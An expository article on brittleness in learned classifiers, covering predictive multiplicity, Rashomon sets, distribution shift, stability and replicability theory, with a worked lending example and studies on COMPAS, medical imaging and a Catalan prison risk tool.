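# Brittleness in learned classifiers: rare cases, outliers and inconsistent decisions over time

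## What makes a classifier brittle

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application, or "tumor" or "no tumor" for a scan. A learned classifier derives its rule from past cases instead of following one written by a programmer. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models, and many are accurate on average. A model that is accurate on average can still be brittle. It may give two nearly identical people different answers, reverse an answer after an update even though the person has not changed, or fail on a situation that its data did not cover.

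### From past cases to a decision

A classifier receives each case as a list of features, which are measured facts such as a loan applicant's income and the length of her credit history. The lender wants to predict whether she will repay. For each past borrower, the lender has a label that records whether they repaid. Training searches among all rules of a chosen form for the one that best reproduces the labels of past cases from their features.

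Training usually produces a model that gives each case a score, a single number that summarizes how likely the outcome is given the features. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a bad loan and a missed good loan cost a lender the same amount, the lender should approve whenever the probability of repayment exceeds one half. If bad loans cost more, the threshold should be higher. The cases whose score equals the threshold make up the decision boundary. With two features, one can draw the boundary as a line on a graph, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other.

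Accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches the true outcome. Developers estimate it on a held-out test set, which consists of labeled cases kept out of training. Accuracy is a crude measure of a model's usefulness. *Classification* gives the example of a model that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for everybody, which is almost always right but has no value for assessing risk.

### One lender, three applicants

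A hypothetical lender has two numbers for each applicant, an income index and a tenure index (time in the current job), both from 0 to 1. Its model computes 0.6 × income + 0.4 × tenure, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. Later it retrains the model on a fresh sample of past loans, and the formula becomes 0.4 × income + 0.6 × tenure.

| Applicant | Income | Tenure | Score, first model | Score, retrained model |
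|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.504 (approve) | 0.496 (decline) |
| B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.496 (decline) | 0.484 (decline) |
| C | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.492 (decline) | 0.508 (approve) |

The first comparison is between **similar cases under one model**. A and B earn the same, and their tenure differs by 0.02, yet the first model approves A and declines B. Any threshold will separate some similar cases, so the split alone is not a defect. It is a defect when the difference that changes the decision is smaller than the measurement error or has no bearing on the outcome. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested a difference that should not have mattered by having language models decide whether a complaint deserved a monetary remedy and varying only the writing style. Two style versions of the same complaint got different monetary decisions 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of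 the time from GPT-5-mini. Average gaps between styles were small (older-sounding writing gained 0.014 of a remedy tier over younger-sounding writing with GPT-4o-mini), so an audit of group averages alone would have missed the instability.

The next comparison is of **the same case under two equally good models**. A and C trade places between the two columns of scores, although neither applicant has changed. If both would repay, the first model is right about A and wrong about C, and the retrained model is wrong about A and right about C. If both would default, each model still gets one right and one wrong. B gets the same decision from both models, so accuracy over the three applicants is identical. Accuracy would differ, by two cases, only if A and C had different outcomes. The lender may never find out which of these holds, because an applicant it declines leaves no repayment record.

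Both models' scores contain the same term, half the sum of income and tenure. The first model adds a tenth of the difference (income minus tenure), and the retrained model subtracts it. For A and C the sum is exactly 1.00, so the shared term equals the threshold and each model's decision depends only on the difference term.

Such disagreement between models of about equal accuracy is called predictive multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found it in a real pool of 78 models that predict reoffending nearly equally well. Two models picked at random agreed on a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. On average, the disagreements lay close to the decision boundary, as A and C do.

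Models that agree are not always correct, though. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, found that models agree more often on the cases they get right, as they must, but sometimes also agree on a wrong diagnosis. The paper interprets these shared errors as a bias the models have in common.

The last comparison is of **the same case at two dates**. If A applies in March and again in September with identical papers, and the lender retrained its model in between, she may be approved the first time and rejected the second. Churn is the share of cases whose predicted class changes when one model replaces another. Consistency over time is desirable only while the correct answer stays the same. If the model doesn't change but people like A no longer repay as they did, she will get the same answer twice, and the second may be wrong.

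### Boundary cases, outliers and edge cases

A, B and C are boundary cases, meaning their scores are close to the threshold. An outlier is a case far from most of the training data, and it need not be close to the threshold. For example, applicant D is a highly paid surgeon who started her job last month, with income 1.00 and tenure 0.10. The first model scores her at 0.64, well above the threshold, but the retrained model scores her at 0.46 and declines her.

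The two decision boundaries cross where both indices equal 0.50 and diverge from there, so the gap between the two models' scores grows with the gap between an applicant's income and tenure indices. If most past borrowers had similar values on both indices, the training data contained little information about how to weigh one against the other, and models that agree about nearly everyone can differ widely about D. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) conclude from earlier work that a prediction is more likely to survive a change of model if it is far from the boundary and robust to small changes in the input. This is sound as a tendency, but D meets both conditions under the first model and still loses her loan under the second.

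"Edge case" has no settled meaning. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter and calls a combination of such values a corner case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as raincoats, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. He also describes a system trained on dry and wet roads. A frozen road is an outlier for this system, while a damp road falls in the gap between the two clusters, and the system might treat it as either dry or wet.

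Koopman's usage is more helpful for classifiers, because what matters is whether the system was built or trained to handle a case, and rarity is only a rough guide to that. Consider applicant E, who is on parental leave, with a temporary income of 0.30 and tenure of 0.60. Neither number is unusual. No feature records the leave, and if the past data contained few people in her position, training could not correct for the missing information. The first model scores her at 0.42 and the retrained one at 0.48, so both decline her. If she would in fact repay, both models are wrong about her even though their decisions agree.

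Koopman goes further and holds that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is by definition an encounter with an edge case. That definition is too broad for lending. People with the same features do not all repay, so a lender's model will make errors even among the applicants it has the most data on, and calling each of those errors an edge case would make the term meaningless.

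### When the population changes

Training data can also become outdated. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, list 28 causes of failure, and they separate obsolete training data from excluded scenarios, missing variants of familiar scenarios, and sparse records on some kinds of people. Distribution shift is the general name for a mismatch between training data and the data a model receives in use. According to *Classification*, such a mismatch is to be expected because applying statistics requires treating a population as a fixed table of cases with fixed weights, but human populations change.

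*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) studies models that track what students know. It sorts distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the features X and the outcome Y changes.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of incoming cases, P(X), while the relation between features and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising in a phone app, and many more young professionals with good pay and short tenure apply. Applicants with any given pair of indices still repay as often as before, but the model must now regularly classify people like D, about whom it had little data.

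*Label shift* is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the distribution of features within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, a mild recession might raise the share of defaulters among applicants from 5% to 10%, while defaulters' applications look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who had a 10% chance of default before the recession now has a chance of about 19%. The correction is fairly simple because every applicant's odds of default are multiplied by the same factor, here about 2.1.

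*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X). After several old manufacturers close, long tenure, once a sign of steady income, becomes a sign of a job about to disappear. The same kinds of people apply with the same documents, but more of those with long tenure default. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens* that identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times. No single factor repairs the scores now, because the weight on tenure is wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods for estimating how common each class is, considers this the hardest type of shift because no procedure can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it is meant to learn.

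Like concept drift, label shift changes P(Y|X), as the recession example shows, but under label shift P(X|Y) stays fixed. Only some authors require P(X) to stay fixed under concept drift. Holzinger and Colletti add that the shifts often occur together in practice.

Google's flu model shows how a correlation that once predicted well can stop doing so. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, Google's researchers noticed in 2008 that searches about flu tracked the illness region by region, and the model they built on this was accurate at first. By 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two, and Google quietly dropped it in 2015. Google released few details, so the diagnosis is partly a guess, but CSET points to changes in how people searched, some of which Google had caused by changing its own product.

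### An older meaning of the word

People called AI programs "brittle" long before most of them learned from data. Expert systems, the leading kind in the early 1980s, applied if-then rules supplied by human specialists. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually could not detect when a problem was beyond them. His main example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. It scored better than practicing physicians when used as intended. But if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the patient would most likely die long before the treatment ended. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described the same weakness as failure on problems the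 builders had not foreseen, and tried to fix it by building a very large store of everyday knowledge.

Learned classifiers have the same fault. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) defines brittleness in nearly the old way, as an inability to adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions, but its examples include much smaller disturbances, such as a branch that hides part of a traffic sign. MYCIN's rules changed only when somebody edited them, whereas retraining can unintentionally move a learned classifier's boundary. MYCIN also returned "unrecognized response" when a user typed in a bacterium it had no entry for. The lender's model returns a score for any two numbers, including D's, and doesn't show whether that score is based on thousands of past borrowers or almost none.

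### Why a held-out test does not show this

A high score on a held-out test is good evidence that a model will be right about most cases from the same population and period. Because of how the score is calculated, it gives almost no information about the three comparisons.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this instability because it is an average over cases scored separately. If A repays and B defaults, the first model is correct on both, and its accuracy doesn't show that their tenure differed by only 0.02. If both repay, the model is wrong about B, but that error counts the same as any other. Finding the instability requires comparing near-identical cases, either existing ones or ones made by altering a real case.

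Test scores also leave out disagreement between models, but for a different reason. A test of one model can't show disagreement with another. When developers test two models, they compare only the totals, where A and C cancel out as they did in the lender's, so the disagreement is visible only in the case-by-case predictions.

Developers lack the later data that would show whether a classifier will fail over time. They normally draw the test set from the same period as the training set, so a relation that is about to break still holds in both. Holzinger and Colletti warn that a model can do well on such a test but fail on later data. In 2008, the flu model would have passed a test on any searches held back from that year.

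## What theory says about equally accurate models

The accuracy of two equally good models on a held-out test gives an upper limit on how often they disagree, but not the actual rate. If each model is wrong about 1% of cases, they can disagree about at most 2%. Theorists have derived several limits of this kind and have also studied when training twice produces nearly the same model.

### The Rashomon set

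In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many models can often fit a dataset about equally accurately but differ in which features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. He saw it as a problem for explanation, because if predicted defaults depend mainly on low income in one model and on short tenure in an equally accurate one, a researcher has no grounds for reporting either as the explanation.

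The collection of such models now has a formal definition. Let H be the family of models a developer will consider, such as all weighted sums of income and tenure with a threshold. Let L(h) be the share of cases in a dataset that model h gets wrong, and let h* be the model in H with the lowest error. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

If the lender's best model is wrong about 20% of past borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family with an error of 21% or less. A tolerance this small could exclude a model that is actually better, because an error of 20% measured on 1,000 test cases has a margin of about 2.5 points either way. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* sets ε by a statistical test and keeps every model whose accuracy is not significantly different from the best one's.

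*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shifted the focus from the explanations equally accurate models give to the decisions they produce. Two models can weigh the features differently and still give every applicant the same decision. To measure how many people the choice of model affects, the paper compares the other models in the set with a baseline, the model the developer would otherwise deploy. **Ambiguity** is the share of cases that at least one model in the set classifies differently from the baseline. **Discrepancy** is the largest share of cases that any single model in the set classifies differently from the baseline.

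Their smallest example has 100 cases and two yes-or-no features. The correct class is positive when exactly one feature is present, and each combination of features occurs 25 times. No linear model can get all four groups right. The best ones get three right, and there are four ways to do that:

| Features | Correct class | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | − | − | − | − | + |
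| 0, 1 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | − | + | − | − | − |

All four models have an error of 25%. Any two of them differ on 50 of the 100 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever model is chosen as the baseline, on every case at least one other model disagrees with it, so ambiguity is 100%. More test data of the same kind would not help choose between the models, because they would tie again.

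Ambiguity is the number of applicants whose outcome depends on which model the lender picked, so it is the measure an applicant should care about. A lender about to replace its model would look at discrepancy, the largest number of decisions that switching to another model in the set could change. Neither measure reliably predicts the other. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both to risk scores and reports the worst discrepancy in a dataset on rearrest and the worst ambiguity in a dataset on apnea.

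### Counting votes

A case counts as ambiguous whether one model in a thousand dissents or half of them do. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a measure that separates these situations. Self-consistency, as they define it, is the probability that two models agree on a given case when the same training process produced both from different samples of equal size. To estimate it, they resample the training data B times, train a model on each resample, and let the models vote. If B0 models vote for one class and B1 for the other,

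self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1))

The denominator is the number of ways to draw two different models in order, and 2·B0·B1 of those draws produce two models that disagree. With 101 models, a 90–11 split gives 0.80 and a 70–31 split gives 0.57. A unanimous vote gives 1 and the most even split, 51–50, gives just under 0.50, so 0.57 is close to the bottom of the range. If only one of the 101 models disagrees with the rest, the value is still 0.98, but that one model is enough to make the case ambiguous if its error is within the tolerance.

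The formula for self-consistency does not include the correct answer, so a unanimous vote scores 1 even when it is wrong. Self-consistency is a property of the training process, not of any one model, so a lender that has trained only one model cannot measure it.

### How far accurate models can disagree

With two classes, if two models give different answers on a case, exactly one of them is wrong. The cases they disagree on are therefore the ones that only the first gets wrong plus the ones that only the second gets wrong:

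disagreement = error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × (share of cases both get wrong)

Suppose two models are each wrong about 200 of 1,000 applicants. If they are wrong about the same 200, they never disagree. If they share 150 errors, they disagree about 100 applicants. If they share none, they disagree about 400, so two models with 20% error can differ on up to 40% of cases. Marx and colleagues give the same limit for a whole Rashomon set, where discrepancy is at most 2R + ε and R is the baseline's error. The four models in the table reach this limit, since their error is 25% and any two differ on 50% of cases.

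High accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, but this limit protects people less when the outcome is rare. Suppose that ten of 1,000 patients are ill. One model classifies everyone as healthy and makes ten errors. Another flags all ten ill patients and ten healthy ones, so it also makes ten errors. Both models have an error rate of 1% and they disagree about only 2% of patients, but that 2% includes everyone who is ill.

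Models with low error can still have high ambiguity, which is the share of cases on which at least two of them differ. If 100 models each get a different 1% of cases wrong, any two differ on only 2% of cases, but on every case one model differs from the other 99.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Singh and Castillo, extends the argument to any finite number of two-class models. Take K models with average error L. Let μ = K·L, which is the number of models that are wrong about an average case, and let δ be the fractional part of μ. By their Proposition 1, average self-consistency over the dataset is at least

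1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

For ten models with an average error of 20%, μ is 2 and δ is 0, so the bracket equals 2 × 8 = 16. Ten models form 45 pairs, so average agreement is at least (45 − 16)/45 = 29/45, or 64%.

The proof counts the pairs of models that disagree on each case. If r of the K models are wrong about a case, r(K − r) pairs disagree on it. For a fixed total number of errors, the number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors spread as evenly as possible over the cases. With ten models, that means exactly two are wrong about every applicant. Agreement rises as the errors concentrate on fewer applicants. It is 73% if four models are wrong about one half of the applicants and none about the other half, and 100% if all ten are wrong about the same fifth. For two models, the formula gives a minimum agreement of 60%, which matches the 40% disagreement derived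 above. As the number of models grows, the minimum approaches 68%, because with only two classes, at least two of any three models must agree.

Every model in a Rashomon set has an error of at most L(h*) + ε, so a developer can compute a guarantee for the whole set after training only h*.

### When disagreement equals error

The bounds allow a wide range of disagreement, and experiments suggested where neural networks fall within it. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on identical data and varied only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. The two networks in a pair disagreed about as often as each was wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test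 images. When the training images differed too, the error was 33.6% and the disagreement 34.8%.

This is called the generalization disagreement equality. If it holds for two-class models with 20% error, two models disagree on 20% of cases, halfway between the extremes, and each shares half its errors with the other. The equality is appealing because counting disagreements requires no labels. A lender could run two models on this month's applicants and estimate their error years before the loans come due.

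Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds, on average over training runs, if the models are calibrated as a group. This means that the share of models predicting an outcome matches how often it occurs. For example, among applicants whom 70% of the models expect to repay, 70% do repay. With two classes, two randomly drawn models disagree about an applicant in that group with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A randomly drawn model is wrong if it predicts default and the applicant repays (0.3 × 0.7) or if it predicts repayment and the applicant defaults (0.7 × 0.3), which also totals 0.42. The two rates are equal at every other vote share too, so they are equal overall. If only half the applicants in that group repaid, the models would not be calibrated, and the error would rise to 0.50 while disagreement stayed at 0.42.

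The condition can fail completely. If the lender fits its weights with a procedure that has no randomness and reruns it on the same data, every run returns the same model, so disagreement is zero however large the error is.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using the equality to estimate error is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and a developer who has labels can measure the error directly. It is also unsafe to assume that calibration carries over to new data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and was worse overall on a second collection that mixed in images from another source. Jiang and colleagues accept that they cannot say in advance when calibration will hold, although they think developers can assume it on data like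 the training data.

One of Kirsch and Gal's own results favors the other side, since error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement even where calibration was poor. They say that the calibration theory doesn't explain why. The equality therefore looks like a reasonable rule of thumb for neural networks on familiar data. It has the least support after the population has changed, which is when a lender without repayment records would most want to use it. It also applies only to totals. Disagreement is higher than error in many individual cases and lower in many others, and these differences happen to cancel out.

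### Small changes in the training data

Other theory concerns how much a model changes when its training data change. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2001) call a learner stable if its solution changes little when the training set changes a little. In the strictest common version, removing any one training example changes the loss (a numerical penalty for error) on any case by no more than a fixed amount. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses such guarantees to bound how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

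The course notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* give the fixed amount as C²/(λn) for linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, where n is the number of training cases, λ is the strength of the penalty, and C reflects the size of the feature values. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, the amount is 0.01 for 1,000 past loans and 0.001 for 10,000. If the same limits apply to the lender's scores, Applicant A, who scored 0.504 against a threshold of 0.50, could lose her loan because of a single record in the smaller dataset but not in the larger one.

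This is far from a guarantee that decisions will stay the same. The theorem limits how much the loss can change, and an arbitrarily small change is enough to flip a case that lies on the threshold. It also covers the removal of only one example, while the lender retrains on a completely new sample. Replacing all n loans one at a time multiplies the limit by n, giving C²/λ, which doesn't shrink as the number of loans grows. A stronger penalty lowers this limit by making the model depend less on its data, and a model that ignored its data would be perfectly stable. But the penalty also reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly if the model must memorize rare examples to get similar cases right.

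### Similar people and hard thresholds

Stability compares models trained on similar data. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) instead gives a mathematical condition for one model to treat similar people alike. It assumes a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people, x and y, are for the task. A classifier assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the Lipschitz condition requires that the outcome probabilities of any two people differ by at most d(x, y). If A and B are at distance 0.02, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points.

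No hard threshold can satisfy this condition if applicants can vary continuously. If we change an approved applicant's file in tiny steps until it matches a declined applicant's, the decision flips at some step. The files on either side of that step are nearly identical, but their approval probabilities are 1 and 0, however small the step. The lender's score satisfies the condition because it changes gradually with income and tenure, so the violation comes from converting the score into a yes-or-no decision.

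A lender could satisfy the condition by deciding close cases at random. Suppose the distance between two applicants is ten times the difference in their scores, up to a maximum of 1. The lender could then let the chance of approval rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. A would have a 54% chance and B, who scored 0.496, a 46% chance, and this eight-point gap is the most their distance allows. The lender would treat A and B consistently, but if A applied twice on the same day, the two answers would match only about half the time. A graded outcome, such as an interest rate that falls as the score rises, would avoid both problems, but it isn't an option when the decision must be yes or no.

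The condition also depends on a distance that someone has to supply. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) supports choosing it from outside the model, for example through a human arbiter. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the requirement with a small slack term, yet still concludes that no method that learns from samples alone can guarantee the condition for every pair of people. Auditors who test for it must also decide how close two people have to be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) argues that most researchers have refined the distance but left this cutoff vague, and attributes much of the inconsistency between fairness evaluations to that vagueness.

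### Getting the same model twice

Stability allows a model to change slightly. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell, 2022) sets a stricter standard. An algorithm run on two independent samples from the same population, with the same stored random numbers, must return exactly the same model with probability at least 1 − ρ. Later authors call such algorithms replicable.

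Rounding is the basic technique. Suppose the lender is estimating the repayment rate in a population where about half of borrowers repay. Estimates from two samples of 10,000 loans typically differ by about 0.006. The lender rounds both to a grid with a spacing of 0.05, using the stored random numbers to position the grid. The two runs return different values only if a rounding boundary falls between the estimates, which happens about 11% of the time. To bring that down to about 1%, the estimates must be ten times closer together, which takes 100 times as much data, or a million loans per sample. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of cases any method needs to estimate a proportion replicably grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the allowed probability that two runs differ.

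Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, asked what is possible if the two runs don't share random numbers. Suppose a lender's algorithm looks at a sample of fixed size and returns one of two rules, "approve everyone" or "decline everyone". If nobody in the population repays, it should almost always return "decline everyone", and if everybody repays, "approve everyone". As the true repayment rate moves from 0 to 1, the probability of "approve everyone" changes continuously, so at some rate it must equal one half. At that rate, two independent runs match only half the time. A larger sample narrows the range of repayment rates where runs often disagree but can't eliminate it.

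Chase and colleagues used a topological version of this argument to show that, for many learning tasks, no amount of data makes a match nearly certain in every population. Some of these tasks still allow a weaker guarantee, that nearly every run will return a model from the same short list.

Storing the random numbers avoids the obstacle by fixing an arbitrary choice in advance. One position of the grid may lead to approval for A and another to refusal. Replicable training will then usually give her the same decision after every update, but a different initial draw could have reversed it. The guarantee also requires both samples to come from the same population, so it no longer holds when the population of borrowers changes.

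### Where real datasets fall

According to the theorems, two models that each have 20% error can disagree on zero to 40% of cases, and only measurement can show where a particular problem falls in that range. Marx and colleagues measured disagreement by exhaustive search. For each person in a dataset, they looked for the most accurate linear model that reverses the baseline's prediction for that person, and they counted the person as ambiguous if the model's error stayed within the tolerance. To measure discrepancy, they looked for the model within the tolerance that disagrees with the baseline on the most cases.

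One dataset came from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The best linear model had an error of 32.7%, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound on discrepancy is about 66%. The largest discrepancy the search found was 17%. Ambiguity was 44% on this dataset and ranged from 4% to 53% across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates. Random pairs of the Catalan prison models agreed 91% of the time, so those models were also far from their worst case.

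The result depends heavily on which models a researcher considers. When Marx and colleagues replaced the search with a pool of 1,100 regression models that differed only in their penalties, ambiguity on the same COMPAS data was 10% and discrepancy was 7%. A pool like this can reveal conflicts between equally good models but can't rule them out. A second criterion didn't settle the choice of model either, since 102 of the models within one point of the best were also within one point of the best on a measure of equal accuracy between racial groups.

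Ambiguity can also differ by race. On a related dataset about violent offenses, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports a different order in its rearrest data, with 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

These searches establish that a contrary model exists in the set, but not how likely a developer is to end up with it. If the only models that reverse a defendant's prediction are ones built specifically to do so, ordinary retraining may never produce one. To estimate the chance, a researcher has to run the training process many times and count how often the prediction changes.

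## Experiments that train the same model many times

Researchers measure how often ordinary retraining changes the decision about a person by training the model dozens or hundreds of times, changing one factor between runs, and comparing the decisions each person receives.

### The design, step by step

To run this experiment, the lender would first fix the task, meaning the features, the definition of default, the type of model and the approval threshold. It would set some past applicants aside as test cases and train a model on the rest. Then it would change one part of the training setup, train again, and repeat this perhaps 100 times. Every model would score every test case, producing a grid with a row for each applicant and a column for each model. The columns give the models' accuracies, which are usually close together. The rows show which applicants get the same answer from every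 model and which get answers that depend on the run.

What an experiment measures depends on what changes between training runs. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, shows how much a decision depends on chance inside the training procedure. In a neural network, the seed sets the starting weights or the order of the training examples. Changing the training sample shows how much the decision depends on which past borrowers happened to be included, and changing the recorded labels shows how much it depends on how those borrowers' loans happened to turn out.

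Researchers can rarely collect a completely new sample of past cases, so they simulate one with the bootstrap. They draw n cases at random from a file of n, putting each one back after drawing it. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. Many real updates change the data less than this, because most of the old cases stay in the file.

### Resampled models on the COMPAS data

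Cooper and colleagues applied this design to the standard datasets in fairness research and trained several million models in all. Their COMPAS dataset has 404 features for each of 6,167 people, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. In one experiment they trained 101 random forests, each of which combines many decision trees that sort cases through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Each forest learned from its own bootstrap sample, and all 101 classified the same test cases.

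About half of the test cases had self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. For those people the forests split almost evenly, so the decision from any single forest was almost random. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten different divisions into training and test cases and got nearly the same curve each time, so one unlucky division can't explain the result. The forests also misclassified 36% to 37% of people, an error rate high enough to allow a lot of disagreement.

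COMPAS was an extreme case. On Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, most people had self-consistency above 0.9, though men got less consistent predictions than women. On COMPAS, the distributions of self-consistency for white and non-white people were almost identical.

Cooper and colleagues also found that on some tasks, including COMPAS, single models had very different error rates for each group from one run to the next, so a fairness audit of one model might find a large gap between groups or almost none. This is a good reason not to audit only one training run. Their evidence is weaker for the claim that most gaps nearly vanish after averaging over many models. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, they report false-positive rates on COMPAS of 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people.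 But in their results each group's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to its total error, so both must be shares of everyone in the group. A false-positive rate is normally a share of the people who did not reoffend. Recalculated that way from the same results, the rates are about 29% and 21%, a gap of eight points instead of two.

Medical statisticians use the bootstrap on models that estimate a patient's risk. *Stability of Clinical Prediction Models Developed Using Statistical or Machine Learning Methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) compares each patient's estimated risk across models trained on resampled data. A risk that moves from 5% to 15% therefore counts as unstable even if a doctor would treat the patient the same way at either value. According to *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch and colleagues), Riley and Collins recommend training at least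 200 such models, which often takes too much computation for modern neural networks.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their starting weights

Lockfisch and colleagues changed the seed instead. They used five kinds of medical image (abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four neural network designs. Each network started with weights trained on ordinary photographs, except for a new final layer with random starting weights. They trained 50 copies for each of the 20 combinations, plus 500 models to compare network sizes, or 1,500 in total. Within a combination, all copies used the same images, settings and hardware.

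An image counted as unstable if at least one of the 50 copies classified it differently from the rest. With the ConvNeXt design, 1.2% of blood cell images were unstable, while with EfficientNetB2, 50% of breast ultrasounds were. The blood cell networks were trained on 11,959 images and were about 99% accurate. The ultrasound networks were trained on only 546 images and were about 88% accurate. Two randomly chosen ultrasound networks still agreed on 89% of images, so the instability would affect a typical patient less than the 50% figure suggests.

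In all 16 combinations with a reported average accuracy, the copies disagreed less often than they were wrong, at between 40% and 92% of their error rate. The rule of thumb that two networks disagree about as often as each is wrong therefore overestimated disagreement here. On retinal scans, for example, the EfficientNetB2 copies misclassified 12% of images but disagreed on only 5%, so most of their errors fell on the same images. This overlap is unsurprising, since the copies shared nearly all their starting weights and all their training images. A hospital that retrains on new images should expect more disagreement than these copies showed.

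Whether all these networks were "equally valid" depends on the statistical test. Lockfisch and colleagues compared accuracies with a test that excluded only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment. That test is weak on small datasets. With 156 ultrasound test images, the best network of one design was wrong 9.6% of the time, and a network with twice that error rate would still have counted as its equal. They also ran a test that compares two networks image by image, and it separated many more. For CT scans with ConvNeXt, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. That comparison is biased toward finding differences, because they chose the best network using the same images. Still, some of the conflicting diagnoses probably came from worse networks, which a developer could reject with a larger test set.

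Copies of a larger network agreed more often only when the larger network was also more accurate. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that more complex models would conflict more, since they can draw more intricate boundaries. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a version of EfficientNet with 5.3 million adjustable weights and one with 19.5 million. On retinal scans, the larger version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and unanimity by 12.8 points. On the other three kinds of image, accuracy and unanimity each changed by less than one point.

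These totals combine changes in both directions. On breast ultrasounds, 30.8% of the 156 images either gained or lost unanimity. Given the net gain of 12.8 points, 34 images became unanimous and 14 stopped being unanimous. The diagnoses for those 14 images depended more on the seed under the more accurate design.

### The Catalan prison tool

Most research on predictive multiplicity uses public benchmark datasets, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* uses records from RisCanvi, a tool that has supported decisions in Catalan prisons since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about an inmate to rate their risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Of these facts, 20 are fixed, such as age at the first offense, and 23 can change, such as education. Prison staff consider the rating when they assess requests for parole, changes to sentence conditions and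 rehabilitation programs.

Singh and Castillo assembled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and determined whether each release was followed by a return to prison for a new crime within five years. They built possible replacements for RisCanvi's model, rather than retraining it, in two steps. An optimization program first searched for the points system (a model with whole-number weights) with the lowest error. No weight could be negative, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise an inmate's score. The program then searched among models within one percentage point of that error for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs with different seeds produced the pool of 78 models.

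The 91% average agreement between these models was measured on the 1,881 people released in 2019. The weight on a given feature varied considerably from model to model, so the models were not near-copies. If they were wrong about 35% of people, as the points systems from the initial step were, their average agreement could have been as low as 54%.

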